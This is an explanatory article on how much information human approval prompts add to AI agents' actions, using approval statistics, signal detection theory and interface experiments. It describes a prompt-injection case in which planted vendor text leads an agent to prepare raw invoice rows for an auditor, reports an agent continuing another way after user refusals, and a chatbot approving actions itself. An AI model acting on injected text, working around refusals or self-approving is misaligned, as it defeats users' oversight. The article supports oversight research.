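# How much information human approvals add to AI agents' decisions

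## What does it mean for an approval to add information?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. This is roughly the definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude. Because actions can do damage that a wrong answer in a chat window cannot, many agents stop before certain steps and send an approval request, which asks a person to allow or refuse the step. Programmers see these requests most often because they adopted agents first. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026.

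The usual case for approvals is that a person will notice what the model missed, but it is unclear how often that happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Some users may be carefully checking a well-behaved agent, while others may be rubber-stamping, which means approving actions regardless of whether they are good or bad.

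### How an approval request arises

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which specifies a tool and what to do with it, such as deleting a particular file or sending a particular message to a particular address. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. In an approval request, the software holds a call and asks a person whether to run it.

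Each product has its own rules for which calls to hold for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex, the company's programming agent. A sandbox limits what the agent can do at all; by default, it can write only inside the project folder and has no network access. An approval policy sets when the agent must ask, for instance before it edits a file elsewhere or goes online. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, an automated reviewer (a second model) allows or blocks actions in the person's place. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode first applies rules written by the user or the organisation, then lets most reads and edits in the working folder through, and sends nearly everything else to the automated reviewer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty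 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

People therefore see only the actions that the rules don't let through automatically, often a small share. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 crossed its boundary. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone. Measuring how often a reviewer sees a harmful action requires counting among the 720, because the rules may have let through mostly harmless actions and held back the risky ones.

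What the person has to judge also varies. Often it is a single command, but it can be a plan that the agent drafts before it changes anything. A Claude Code user can approve a plan and then check every edit, or approve it and switch to auto mode, in which case that one approval replaces most of the later ones. The person may instead review finished work, typically a code change shown as a comparison of old and new lines. By then the commands have already run, and Wu and colleagues point out that a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

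People who review finished code carefully are not reliably careful when they approve commands. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A measurement of one kind of approval should therefore not be used as a measurement of another.

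### One request from proposal to execution

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how much can depend on what an approval prompt leaves out. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. One vendor's note contains planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. Its next tool call would send report.csv to the auditor.

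The software pauses the tool call and asks the user to approve it. Nothing in the prompt looks wrong, because the user has already allowed this tool and approved this recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The problem is where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier.

If the user answers yes, the software runs the call and the auditor receives rows that the user said must not leave. The software should run exactly the call that the user saw, and Hossain and colleagues' design checks again if the details change after the answer. If the user answers no, the file stays where it is, but the task usually goes on. The model receives the refusal and may try another route, ask a question or stop. Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of the cases where an automated reviewer turned down an action.

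### How much people still approve

Anthropic's study of autonomy covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approve, with no manual approvals. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That seems plausible, though the company acknowledges that experienced users may also be setting harder tasks, which need more correction.

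The study used a Claude model to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies build on Claude. The model classified 73% of calls as having a human in the loop "in some way" and 0.8% of actions as irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because manual checks found that the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it detected none. Being in the loop in some way is also a much looser condition than approving the action. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

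These figures describe the arrangement before August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions were at that point starting in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or organisation has configured them otherwise.

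Even users can find it hard to tell who is deciding. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, while its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, offered no way to approve or deny anything. Under a setting called "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user. A log that records an approval but not who gave it is of little use for judging human reviewers.

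Human approval persists mostly where mistakes would be serious. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of designs for agents that run in repeated loops. It finds that 36% include a human approval step, mainly before actions that are destructive, financial, external or in live systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they respond to approval requests and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the 48% figure is probably too high.

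### Counting right and wrong answers

To study a reviewer, we need to know whether each requested action was acceptable and how the reviewer answered. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer answers them all.

| | Acceptable action | Harmful action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 891 | 5 | 896 |
| Refused | 99 | 5 | 104 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

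Three quantities summarise the table:

- The base rate, p, is the share of requests that the reviewer should refuse: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- The catch rate, h, is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer does refuse: 5 of 10, or 50%.
- The false-refusal rate, f, is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses: 99 of 990, or 10%.

"Harmful" here covers anything the reviewer ought to refuse, including an unauthorised action that happens to break nothing. The same command can therefore be harmful in one task and not in another. Practitioners seem to agree: 67% of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed were less willing to grant a request that did not fit what they had asked for. The label also has to be independent of the reviewer's answer, or the reviewer will be right by definition. Researchers know which requests are harmful in an experiment, but in ordinary use somebody has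 to find out later, which doesn't happen for most approved actions.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment provides real data for a table of this kind. They gave 20 volunteers a conventional approval prompt with a short description of each action. The volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 benign ones, so h was 45% and f about 8%, close to the invented reviewer's rates. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and 54 of the 64 refusals were correct, compared with only 5 of 104 in the invented stream. Reviewers with similar h and f can differ widely in the share of their refusals that are correct, depending on p, so a count of correct refusals means little unless p is also known.

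### Four questions about the same answer

"Does the approval add anything?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ within a single case. Suppose the 1,000 requests come from an agent that handles refund claims for an online shop. The agent proposes to pay each claim, and a clerk approves or refuses the payment. The shop loses $100 when it pays a bad claim and $10 in complaints when it refuses a good one.

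**Does the answer depend on the action's quality?** The clerk's does, because she refuses half of the bad claims and a tenth of the good ones. If she refused 10% of each (h = f = 10%), she would still refuse 100 claims, one bad and 99 good, but her answers would carry no information about which claims were bad, just as if she had approved everything.

Almost everything the clerk's answers seemed to reveal was already in the fraud score the agent had computed. The score was high for 130 claims, 6 of them bad. The clerk, who sees the score, refused only claims in that group. She refused 5 of the 6 bad claims (83%) and 99 of the 124 good ones (80%), so within the group her refusals barely distinguished bad claims from good ones. The information her answers add beyond what the agent already had is the residual information, and finding it requires comparing claims that looked alike to the agent.

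**Would it change the decision for the better?** It would not, because her five correct refusals save the shop $500 and her 99 wrong ones cost $990. Fewer than 5% of the claims she refuses are bad, so at these prices the shop does best to pay every claim, whatever she answers. The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after seeing a signal instead of before, and here it is zero. If a bad claim cost $1,000, obeying her refusals would gain the shop $4,010 compared with paying every claim, but refusing all 130 high-score claims without asking her would gain it $4,760.

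**Did outcomes differ because the approval step existed?** Yes, they improved because the refund form warns customers that a person checks claims, so fewer people try to cheat. Suppose that in a comparable month with no clerk and no warning, 1,000 claims include 25 bad ones and the shop pays them all, losing $2,500 on the bad ones. With the clerk, it loses $500 on the bad claims she lets through and $990 on her wrong refusals, a total of $1,490. The step therefore saves about $1,000. The table does not show this effect, which can be found only by comparing outcomes with and without the step.

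A refusal can also be informative without changing the outcome. A reviewer may rightly refuse a harmful command, but the agent may then reach the same result with a different command, or a later safeguard might have stopped the original one anyway.

People also want approvals for reasons that have little to do with information, such as responsibility and consent. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reads every line the agent writes, because colleagues make decisions that rely on the developer knowing how the code works. As for consent, the Anthropic documentation states that even in auto mode, Claude Code sends a person any call to a tool whose maker has marked it as needing the user's own answer. Consent helps to make the action acceptable, whereas the clerk's approval only judges it. But consent requires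 that the person understood the request. The user who lets report.csv go to the auditor has agreed to send a file, but has hardly consented to release the invoice rows inside it.

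## What do approval and override rates show?

The approval rate is the easiest thing to measure about human review, because it requires only a log of answers and no knowledge of which actions were harmful. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's August figure was 97%, and over the period it covers, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them.

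The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that reviewers had become more careless, or equally that the agent had improved and was asking for fewer things that deserved a refusal. Neither source for these figures explains how Anthropic counted, so some of the change may also come from a difference in method.

### Which prompts the rate covers

An approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, and many Claude Code users have chosen to see fewer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran it from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic puts the share who allow any shell command at 5%, and another 43% allow anything that runs through a general-purpose program such as Python, which is nearly as broad. 62% of users had at some point bypassed all prompts or clicked "don't ask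 again" for shell commands.

A user who clicks "don't ask again" at the first prompt adds one approval to the count. If she had kept getting prompts and approved 500 of them without looking, she would have added 500. The 97% rate therefore tends to leave out the people least interested in reviewing, because they no longer get prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. We can't tell from these 80 cases how risky automatic approval is, because nobody files a report about a session in which nothing went wrong.

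### What a refusal rate is made of

Suppose a reviewer answers N requests. Of these, pN deserve a refusal, and she refuses a share h of them. The other (1 − p)N are acceptable, and she refuses a share f of those. Adding the two groups of refusals and dividing by N gives the refusal rate, r, which is one minus the approval rate:

r = p·h + (1 − p)·f

For the invented reviewer with 1,000 requests, this comes to 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.4%, which matches her 104 refusals. The trouble starts when we try to go backwards from r. Claude Code's r is 3%, and very different reviewers would produce it:

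| Reviewer | p | h | f | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every harmful request and nothing else | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | any | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Catches half of the harmful requests | 1% | 50% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Refuses only acceptable requests | 1% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Even when p is known, the refusal rate doesn't determine the catch rate. If 1% of requests are harmful and people refuse 3% of all requests, the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while f must be between about 2% and 3%. So when harmful requests are rare, the refusal rate mostly measures how often people turn down acceptable actions rather than how often they catch harmful ones.

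To recover h, we need both p and f:

h = (r − (1 − p)·f) / p

Calculating the catch rate from the override rate also requires very precise figures. If 1% of an agent's decisions are wrong and reviewers override 3% of all its decisions, they catch about 53% of the wrong decisions when they override 2.5% of the correct ones, but about 43% when they override 2.6%.

It is more practical to have experts check a sample of the refusals and a sample of the approvals. Call v the share of refusals that were correct and m the share of approvals that were mistakes. The reviewer caught r·v of all requests and missed (1 − r)·m, so

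h = r·v / (r·v + (1 − r)·m)

If a sixth of the refusals were correct and 0.5% of the approvals were mistakes, h is about 51%. But a sample of 1,000 approvals would contain only about five mistakes, and could easily contain two or nine by chance, which would change the estimate of h to 72% or 36%. A company would need to check several thousand approvals to get a much more precise estimate.

When harmful requests are common, the refusal rate can put a useful upper limit on the share of them that a reviewer catches. She can't catch more harmful requests than she refuses in total, so h can be at most r/p. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe and volunteers refused 27% of all requests, so they could have caught at most 53% of the unsafe ones. They actually caught 45%. Claude Code's 3% refusal rate would prove that users miss at least half of the harmful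 requests only if those made up 6% or more of the prompts, and Anthropic's account doesn't give that share.

### Does 97% mean that people click without reading?

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If most prompts do, the inference is weak, because a high rate is evidence of reflexive clicking only to the extent that people who checked each prompt carefully would approve fewer of them.

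If 1% of requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused all of them and 1% of the harmless ones would still approve 98% of requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests but blocks most of the dangers planted to test it.

The average also hides differences between users. Every user might refuse 3% of requests, or three quarters might approve everything, as people who never read the requests would, while the rest refuse 12%. The second pattern would support Anthropic's claim about "many users" far better than the overall figure does, and the company could check for it by calculating a rate for each user.

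Anthropic's better argument is the contrast with plans. People reject 39% of plans, so they are clearly willing to say no to Claude Code, and a general habit of agreeing can't explain the 97% approval rate. But a plan arrives once, before the work starts, while command prompts arrive by the dozen during it. People may well read the plan and then approve the commands without reading them.

But people also reject plans for reasons other than safety. A plan can be too ambitious, use the wrong library or misunderstand what the user wanted, and rejecting it is a normal way to get a better one. A command that lists the files in a folder gives users little to disagree with. If users have reason to change 40% of plans but only 2% of commands, reviewing both equally carefully would produce rates close to Anthropic's figures. To tell the explanations apart, the company could record why users reject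 plans and count only the rejections that concern safety.

Users may also be reading selectively. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, but 77% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who approves file listings without reading them but reads deletion requests closely would have a very high approval rate and might still catch most serious dangers.

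Other reviewers may read a prompt carefully and learn nothing, because it doesn't show the information they need to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its incident reports partly to uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from the company's trial rather than the approval rate. In that trial, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

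### Why the rate can change when the reviewer doesn't

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests and refuses 30, so her approval rate is 97%. Her company then introduces rules that let 700 routine actions through without review, all of which she would have approved. She now sees 300 requests and refuses the same 30, so her approval rate falls to 90% even though her decisions haven't changed. Two products with different rules can therefore have different approval rates even if their reviewers are equally good.

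Filters can distort the rate for harmful actions too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated agent, some by answering prompts one at a time and others by first writing rules about what to allow, block or ask about. When an action that overreached the agent's authority led to a prompt, the first group approved it 40% of the time (96 of 238) and the rule-writers 67% (133 of 199). A participant whose rule blocked an action never got a prompt for it, so the remaining prompts may have gone mainly to people who saw nothing wrong with the action. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that writing rules made people careless, and the paper cautions that these figures do not identify an effect of the rules on approval.

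Agents can also learn to propose what people approve. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it instructs the model to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. If the model does so, fewer of its later requests deserve a refusal, and the approval rate rises because the review worked. But the model might instead find a version that looks more acceptable and is no safer, and the approval rate would also rise. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals.

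The same ambiguity affects systems that use past approvals to predict what a user would allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure. A system that learned from them would treat a tired or rushed user's approvals as considered preferences.

### What happened when researchers checked doctors' overrides

Hospitals have a similar problem with drug-safety alerts. Prescribing software compares a drug order with the patient's record and warns the clinician if the order looks dangerous. The clinician can then change the order or override the alert. The roles are reversed from an approval request, because the person proposes the action and the software checks it, but in both cases people must pick out a few serious warnings from many needless interruptions. Medical researchers have also reviewed patients' records to judge whether the overrides were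 right.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Three primary studies show how little the override rate and the share of appropriate overrides reveal about each other. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at drug interaction alerts in primary care, sampling the clinicians who overrode most often. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) looked at alerts in an emergency department in Seoul.

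| Alerts | Override rate | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney-related, outpatients | 78% | 29% (85 of 289 sampled) |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% (338 of 496 sampled) |
| 20 often-overridden alerts, emergency department | 93% | 96% (340 of 355) |

The doctors with the highest override rate also had the highest share of appropriate overrides. The alerts and the criteria differed, so this doesn't show that they were better doctors, but ranking the three groups by override rate would have led to the wrong conclusion. In the kidney study, most of the sampled overrides were mistakes. An override shows that a person disagreed with the software, but not whether the person was right.

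Park and colleagues also report enough data to calculate a catch rate. Of 382 alerts, only 28 were clinically relevant, and the physicians ignored 15 of those. Their catch rate was therefore 46%, even though nearly all their overrides were justified. A physician who ignored every alert would have been right 93% of the time. The catch rate is a rough estimate because it rests on 28 cases and the researchers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant. They had also picked alert types that physicians often overrode, so the figures do not describe the hospital's alerts in general.

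The study also shows that a log can be very misleading. According to the software's log, physicians had heeded 182 of the 382 alerts. But the researchers read the patients' records and counted at least 155 of those cases as overrides, because the physician had then ordered the same drug within 48 hours. A log of agent approvals can mislead in the same way if it doesn't connect a refused command with a similar one that the user approved a minute later.

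### What judges do with warrant applications

Police in the United States often need a judge's approval before they search someone's home or phone. An officer submits a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether it gives good enough reason for the search. This is closer to an agent's approval request, because one party proposes an intrusive action and another allows or refuses it. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley studied 33,465 electronic warrant applications in Utah from March 2017 to January 2020 in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025). Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually.

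These numbers are almost the same as Claude Code's and just as hard to interpret. Officers may have learned what the law requires and stopped submitting weak applications, or judges may be missing weak ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect both. Several officers also told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

Approval rates differed between judges, even within a district. Some approved nearly 100% of applications and others less than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as evidence that the average judge is not rubber-stamping. It shows that some judges refuse many applications, but not that they refuse the right ones. If two judges receive equally good applications and one refuses 20% while the other refuses none, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, whatever the true share of bad applications. We can't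 tell from the approval rates how much of that error is each judge's.

The researchers therefore read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found several with very weak grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA samples from two suspects, without explaining what the DNA had to do with the gun. The researchers could not check refusals in the same way because they could not obtain the text of those applications. A company that wants to measure how often its reviewers wrongly refuse requests has to keep the refused requests.

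### Decision times and edits

Utah's system recorded when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and a tenth of approvals took less than a minute. One application to enter a home at night without knocking was nearly 2,700 words long, and a judge approved it in 46 seconds. The judge can't have read all of it, because that would require reading about 3,500 words a minute, and adults typically read 238.

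Very short times can therefore rule out a full reading. Long times are much weaker evidence of careful review, because the recorded time includes interruptions. A judge may open an application and then take a phone call, and an agent's prompt may wait on the screen while its user is at lunch. Quick decisions are also not always careless. Judges took a median of 1 minute 58 seconds to approve warrants in drunk-driving cases, which follow a standard form, and 3 minutes 11 seconds to approve the others. Similarly, a programmer can recognise a familiar command at a glance.

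It is more useful to ask whether people take longer over harder requests. The Utah judges do seem to have given longer warrant applications more time. When de Figueiredo and colleagues accounted for the judge, the district, the type of warrant and other factors, each additional 600 words added about a minute to the time a judge spent approving an application, a pace closer to scanning than to reading. The simple correlation between length and approval time was only 0.07, probably because a few extremely long reviews obscured the pattern.

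Refusals took much longer than approvals, with a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds compared with 2 minutes 50 seconds. Judges may expect to approve and slow down when something looks wrong. But a judge who refuses must also give a reason, while the approval form is mostly filled in already, so some of the extra time may come from completing the form. The same would happen with an agent if users typed an explanation when they refused. A company could avoid this problem by rating the difficulty of requests beforehand and comparing times across those ratings, regardless of what the user answered.

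The edit rate, the share of proposals that people change before approving them, is another possible sign of attention. An edit shows that somebody read at least part of the proposal. But people edit for style as well as safety, and a good proposal may need no edits, so a low edit rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. An obvious error that a reviewer leaves in place is more revealing. In one Utah warrant application, the officer mistakenly entered a rose gold iPhone as the premises to be searched. The judge approved the application after 39 seconds without correcting the mistake, and the resulting warrant did not identify whose phone the police could search.

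## How much does a yes or no reveal about the action?

A catch rate and a false-refusal rate together describe a reviewer's performance, but comparing reviewers on two numbers at once is hard. Suppose one reviewer catches 45% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 8% of acceptable ones, while another catches 74% and wrongly refuses 27%. The second may be better at recognising harmful actions, or may just refuse more often.

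Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates these two possibilities. Information theory measures how much each answer should change our beliefs about the action.

### Discrimination and leaning

Signal detection theory assumes that every action gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but some harmful actions look routine and some harmless ones look alarming. The reviewer has a threshold of suspicion and refuses any action above it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed analysing AI oversight this way in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

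Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average harmful action and the average acceptable one on this scale of suspicion, in standard deviations. If both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers who saw the conventional prompt had an h of 45% and an f of 8.3%, so their d′ was −0.126 + 1.383, or about 1.26. People with that d′ who saw a harmful and an acceptable action side by side would pick out the harmful one about 81% of the time, while people with a d′ of zero would be guessing.

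The reviewer's leaning is a separate quantity:

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

When c is zero, a reviewer approves harmful actions at the same rate as she refuses acceptable ones. A positive c means she leans towards yes. For the conventional prompt, c was 0.75. The reviewer who catches 74% and wrongly refuses 27% has a c of about zero, but her d′ is also 1.26. She refuses more readily but is no better at telling harmful actions from acceptable ones.

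In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was there, and their c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, but neither d′ nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Each person made only 20 judgements, so the study could have missed a modest change in d′.

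An approval request is partly a recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the action. Rewording the request could therefore change the approval rate without helping reviewers tell good actions from bad ones.

A leaning towards yes is not necessarily a fault. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. In the terms used here, a reviewer should refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from an acceptable one, where

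β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong refusal)/(cost of a wrong approval)

If 1% of requests are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, β is 99. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.26 hardly ever sees evidence that strong, so her best policy is to approve practically everything, which would catch about one harmful action in 800. If a wrong approval is a hundred times as bad as a wrong refusal, β is about 1, and she should behave like the reviewer who catches 74% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 27% of harmless ones. A high approval rate can therefore be a sensible response to rare, minor harms, but it would be reckless if the harms were serious.

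### Measuring an answer in bits

Neither d′ nor c accounts for how common harmful requests are, so they can't show how much an answer should change our estimate of the probability that a particular action is harmful. Mutual information does this. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains it for medical tests, and the same steps work for approvals if we treat the reviewer's answer as the test result.

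The calculation starts with an event's surprise, which is log₂(1/x) bits if the event had probability x. A fair coin landing heads gives 1 bit, an event with a one-in-eight chance gives 3 bits, and a certain event gives none.

Entropy is the average surprise, and it measures how uncertain we are beforehand. For a request that is harmful with probability p, it is

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

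A yes or no can reveal at most 1 bit about whether an action is acceptable, and only when the chance that it is unacceptable is 50%. When that chance is 1%, the answer can reveal at most 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses "acceptable" will nearly always be right.

With the conventional prompt, a volunteer's yes or no removed an average of about 0.13 bits of uncertainty about whether a request was harmful. This is the mutual information, which is the entropy before we see the answer minus the average entropy afterwards. Half of the 240 decisions were on harmful requests, so the entropy beforehand was 1 bit per request. The volunteers refused 64 requests, of which 54 (84%) were harmful, so 0.63 bits remain after a refusal. They approved 176, of which 66 (37.5%) were harmful, so 0.95 bits remain after an approval. The average over all 240 decisions is 0.87 bits.

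For a reviewer who approves everything or refuses at random, the mutual information is zero.

However, mutual information does not measure whether answers are right. A reviewer who approved every harmful action and refused every acceptable one would provide a full bit per answer in this experiment, because anyone who knew her habit could reverse her answers, but her d′ would be strongly negative. It is therefore best to report h and f alongside the number of bits.

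### The ceiling that an approval rate sets

Calculating the mutual information requires knowing which requests were harmful. But a log of answers is enough to set an upper limit, because an answer can't carry more information about the action than the answer's own entropy. If a reviewer says yes almost every time, another yes adds very little information.

This gives limits for Anthropic's figures on Claude Code from August 2026 and for the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported in March:

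| What users answered | Approval rate | Most an answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts, August figure | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| Permission prompts, March figure | 93% | 0.37 bits |
| Plans, August figure | 61% | 0.96 bits |

Users' answers can provide far less information than these limits allow. At a 97% approval rate, an answer provides the full 0.19 bits only if exactly 3% of prompts are harmful and the user refuses only those. A user who refuses 3% of prompts at random provides no information. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a user who refuses half of them and 2.5% of the harmless ones also approves 97%, but each answer provides about 0.016 bits, a twelfth of the limit.

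The uncertainty about the action sets a second limit. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the uncertainty about whether a prompt is harmful is only 0.08 bits, so even a perfect reviewer can provide no more than that per answer on average.

The plan figure likewise shows only that answers about plans could carry about five times as much information as answers about permission prompts.

An answer that says more than yes or no can carry more than one bit. Benish notes that the uncertainty among four equally likely outcomes is 2 bits. If a user corrects the destination of a file and was equally likely to choose any of eight folders, the correction gives the agent 3 bits about where the file belongs. A written reason for a refusal can carry much more. These extra bits concern what the agent should do instead. Whether the original action was acceptable is a yes-or-no question, so even the longest answer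 provides at most one bit about it.

A yes or no also doesn't show how sure the reviewer was. Benish gives the example of a medical test with a d′ of 1 in a population where a fifth of people are ill. Reporting the result as positive or negative provides at best 0.071 bits, a third less than the 0.106 bits from reporting the exact measurement. If reviewers said how suspicious an action looked, they might recover some of the information that a yes or no loses.

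*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 users of a platform for labelling medical images, some of whom gave yes-or-no answers while others estimated probabilities. They looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in a fifth of the images to be labelled. When the practice images had the same share of cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of them with either kind of answer. When the researchers combined nine people's judgements, yes-or-no answers missed 28% and averaged probabilities missed far fewer. An agent usually asks only one person, so asking for a probability may help little unless the system combines it with other evidence.

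### The Cumulative Consent Ledger experiment

Hossain and colleagues compared four interfaces, including the conventional prompt. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had 20 use each interface. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, from an agent handling email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. This produced 960 decisions in total.

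Each of the first three interfaces showed more than the one before:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second interface added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time.

The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result of the action. It quoted the user's restriction and linked the pending action to the relevant earlier steps. Just above the buttons, one statement described the combined effect, which in the invoice example was that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. The statement did not label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the restriction.

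In the table below, d′, c and the bits come from applying the formulas above to the published counts.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | d′ | c | Bits per answer | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 23.4 s |
| Log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 38.6 s |
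| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 33.2 s |

Answers from people who used the ledger carried more than twice as much information as answers to the conventional prompt. Different people used each interface, so the gain did not come from reviewers becoming more skilled, and d′ here measures people together with what they could see. In its framework for human oversight, the 2026 paper *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists badly designed interfaces and too little time among the things that stop people from noticing signs of trouble.

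Better discrimination explains only part of the fall in harmful approvals. People who saw more evidence were also less inclined to approve requests, and refused more of the acceptable ones. If the conventional-prompt group had kept its d′ of 1.26 but refused acceptable requests as often as the ledger group did, it would have approved about 43% of harmful requests. On this estimate, a stricter threshold accounts for about 12 points of the 31-percentage-point difference between the two groups, and better discrimination for the other 19.

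With all four interfaces, 84–85% of refusals were correct. Among approved requests, 37.5% were harmful with the conventional prompt, compared with 22% with the ledger. The ledger therefore helps someone who relies on a yes more than someone who relies on a no, though 22% is still a high rate of harmful approvals.

The evidence that organising the facts helped is weaker than the evidence that showing them did. Hossain and colleagues estimated that the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, after adjusting for the task, its length, the order of requests and differences between volunteers. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have reduced harmful approvals substantially or slightly increased them. The estimate for acceptable requests was also uncertain, at 1.7 points lower,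 with an interval from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher. Ledger users decided about five seconds faster and answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 77% for the log and 57% for the conventional prompt.

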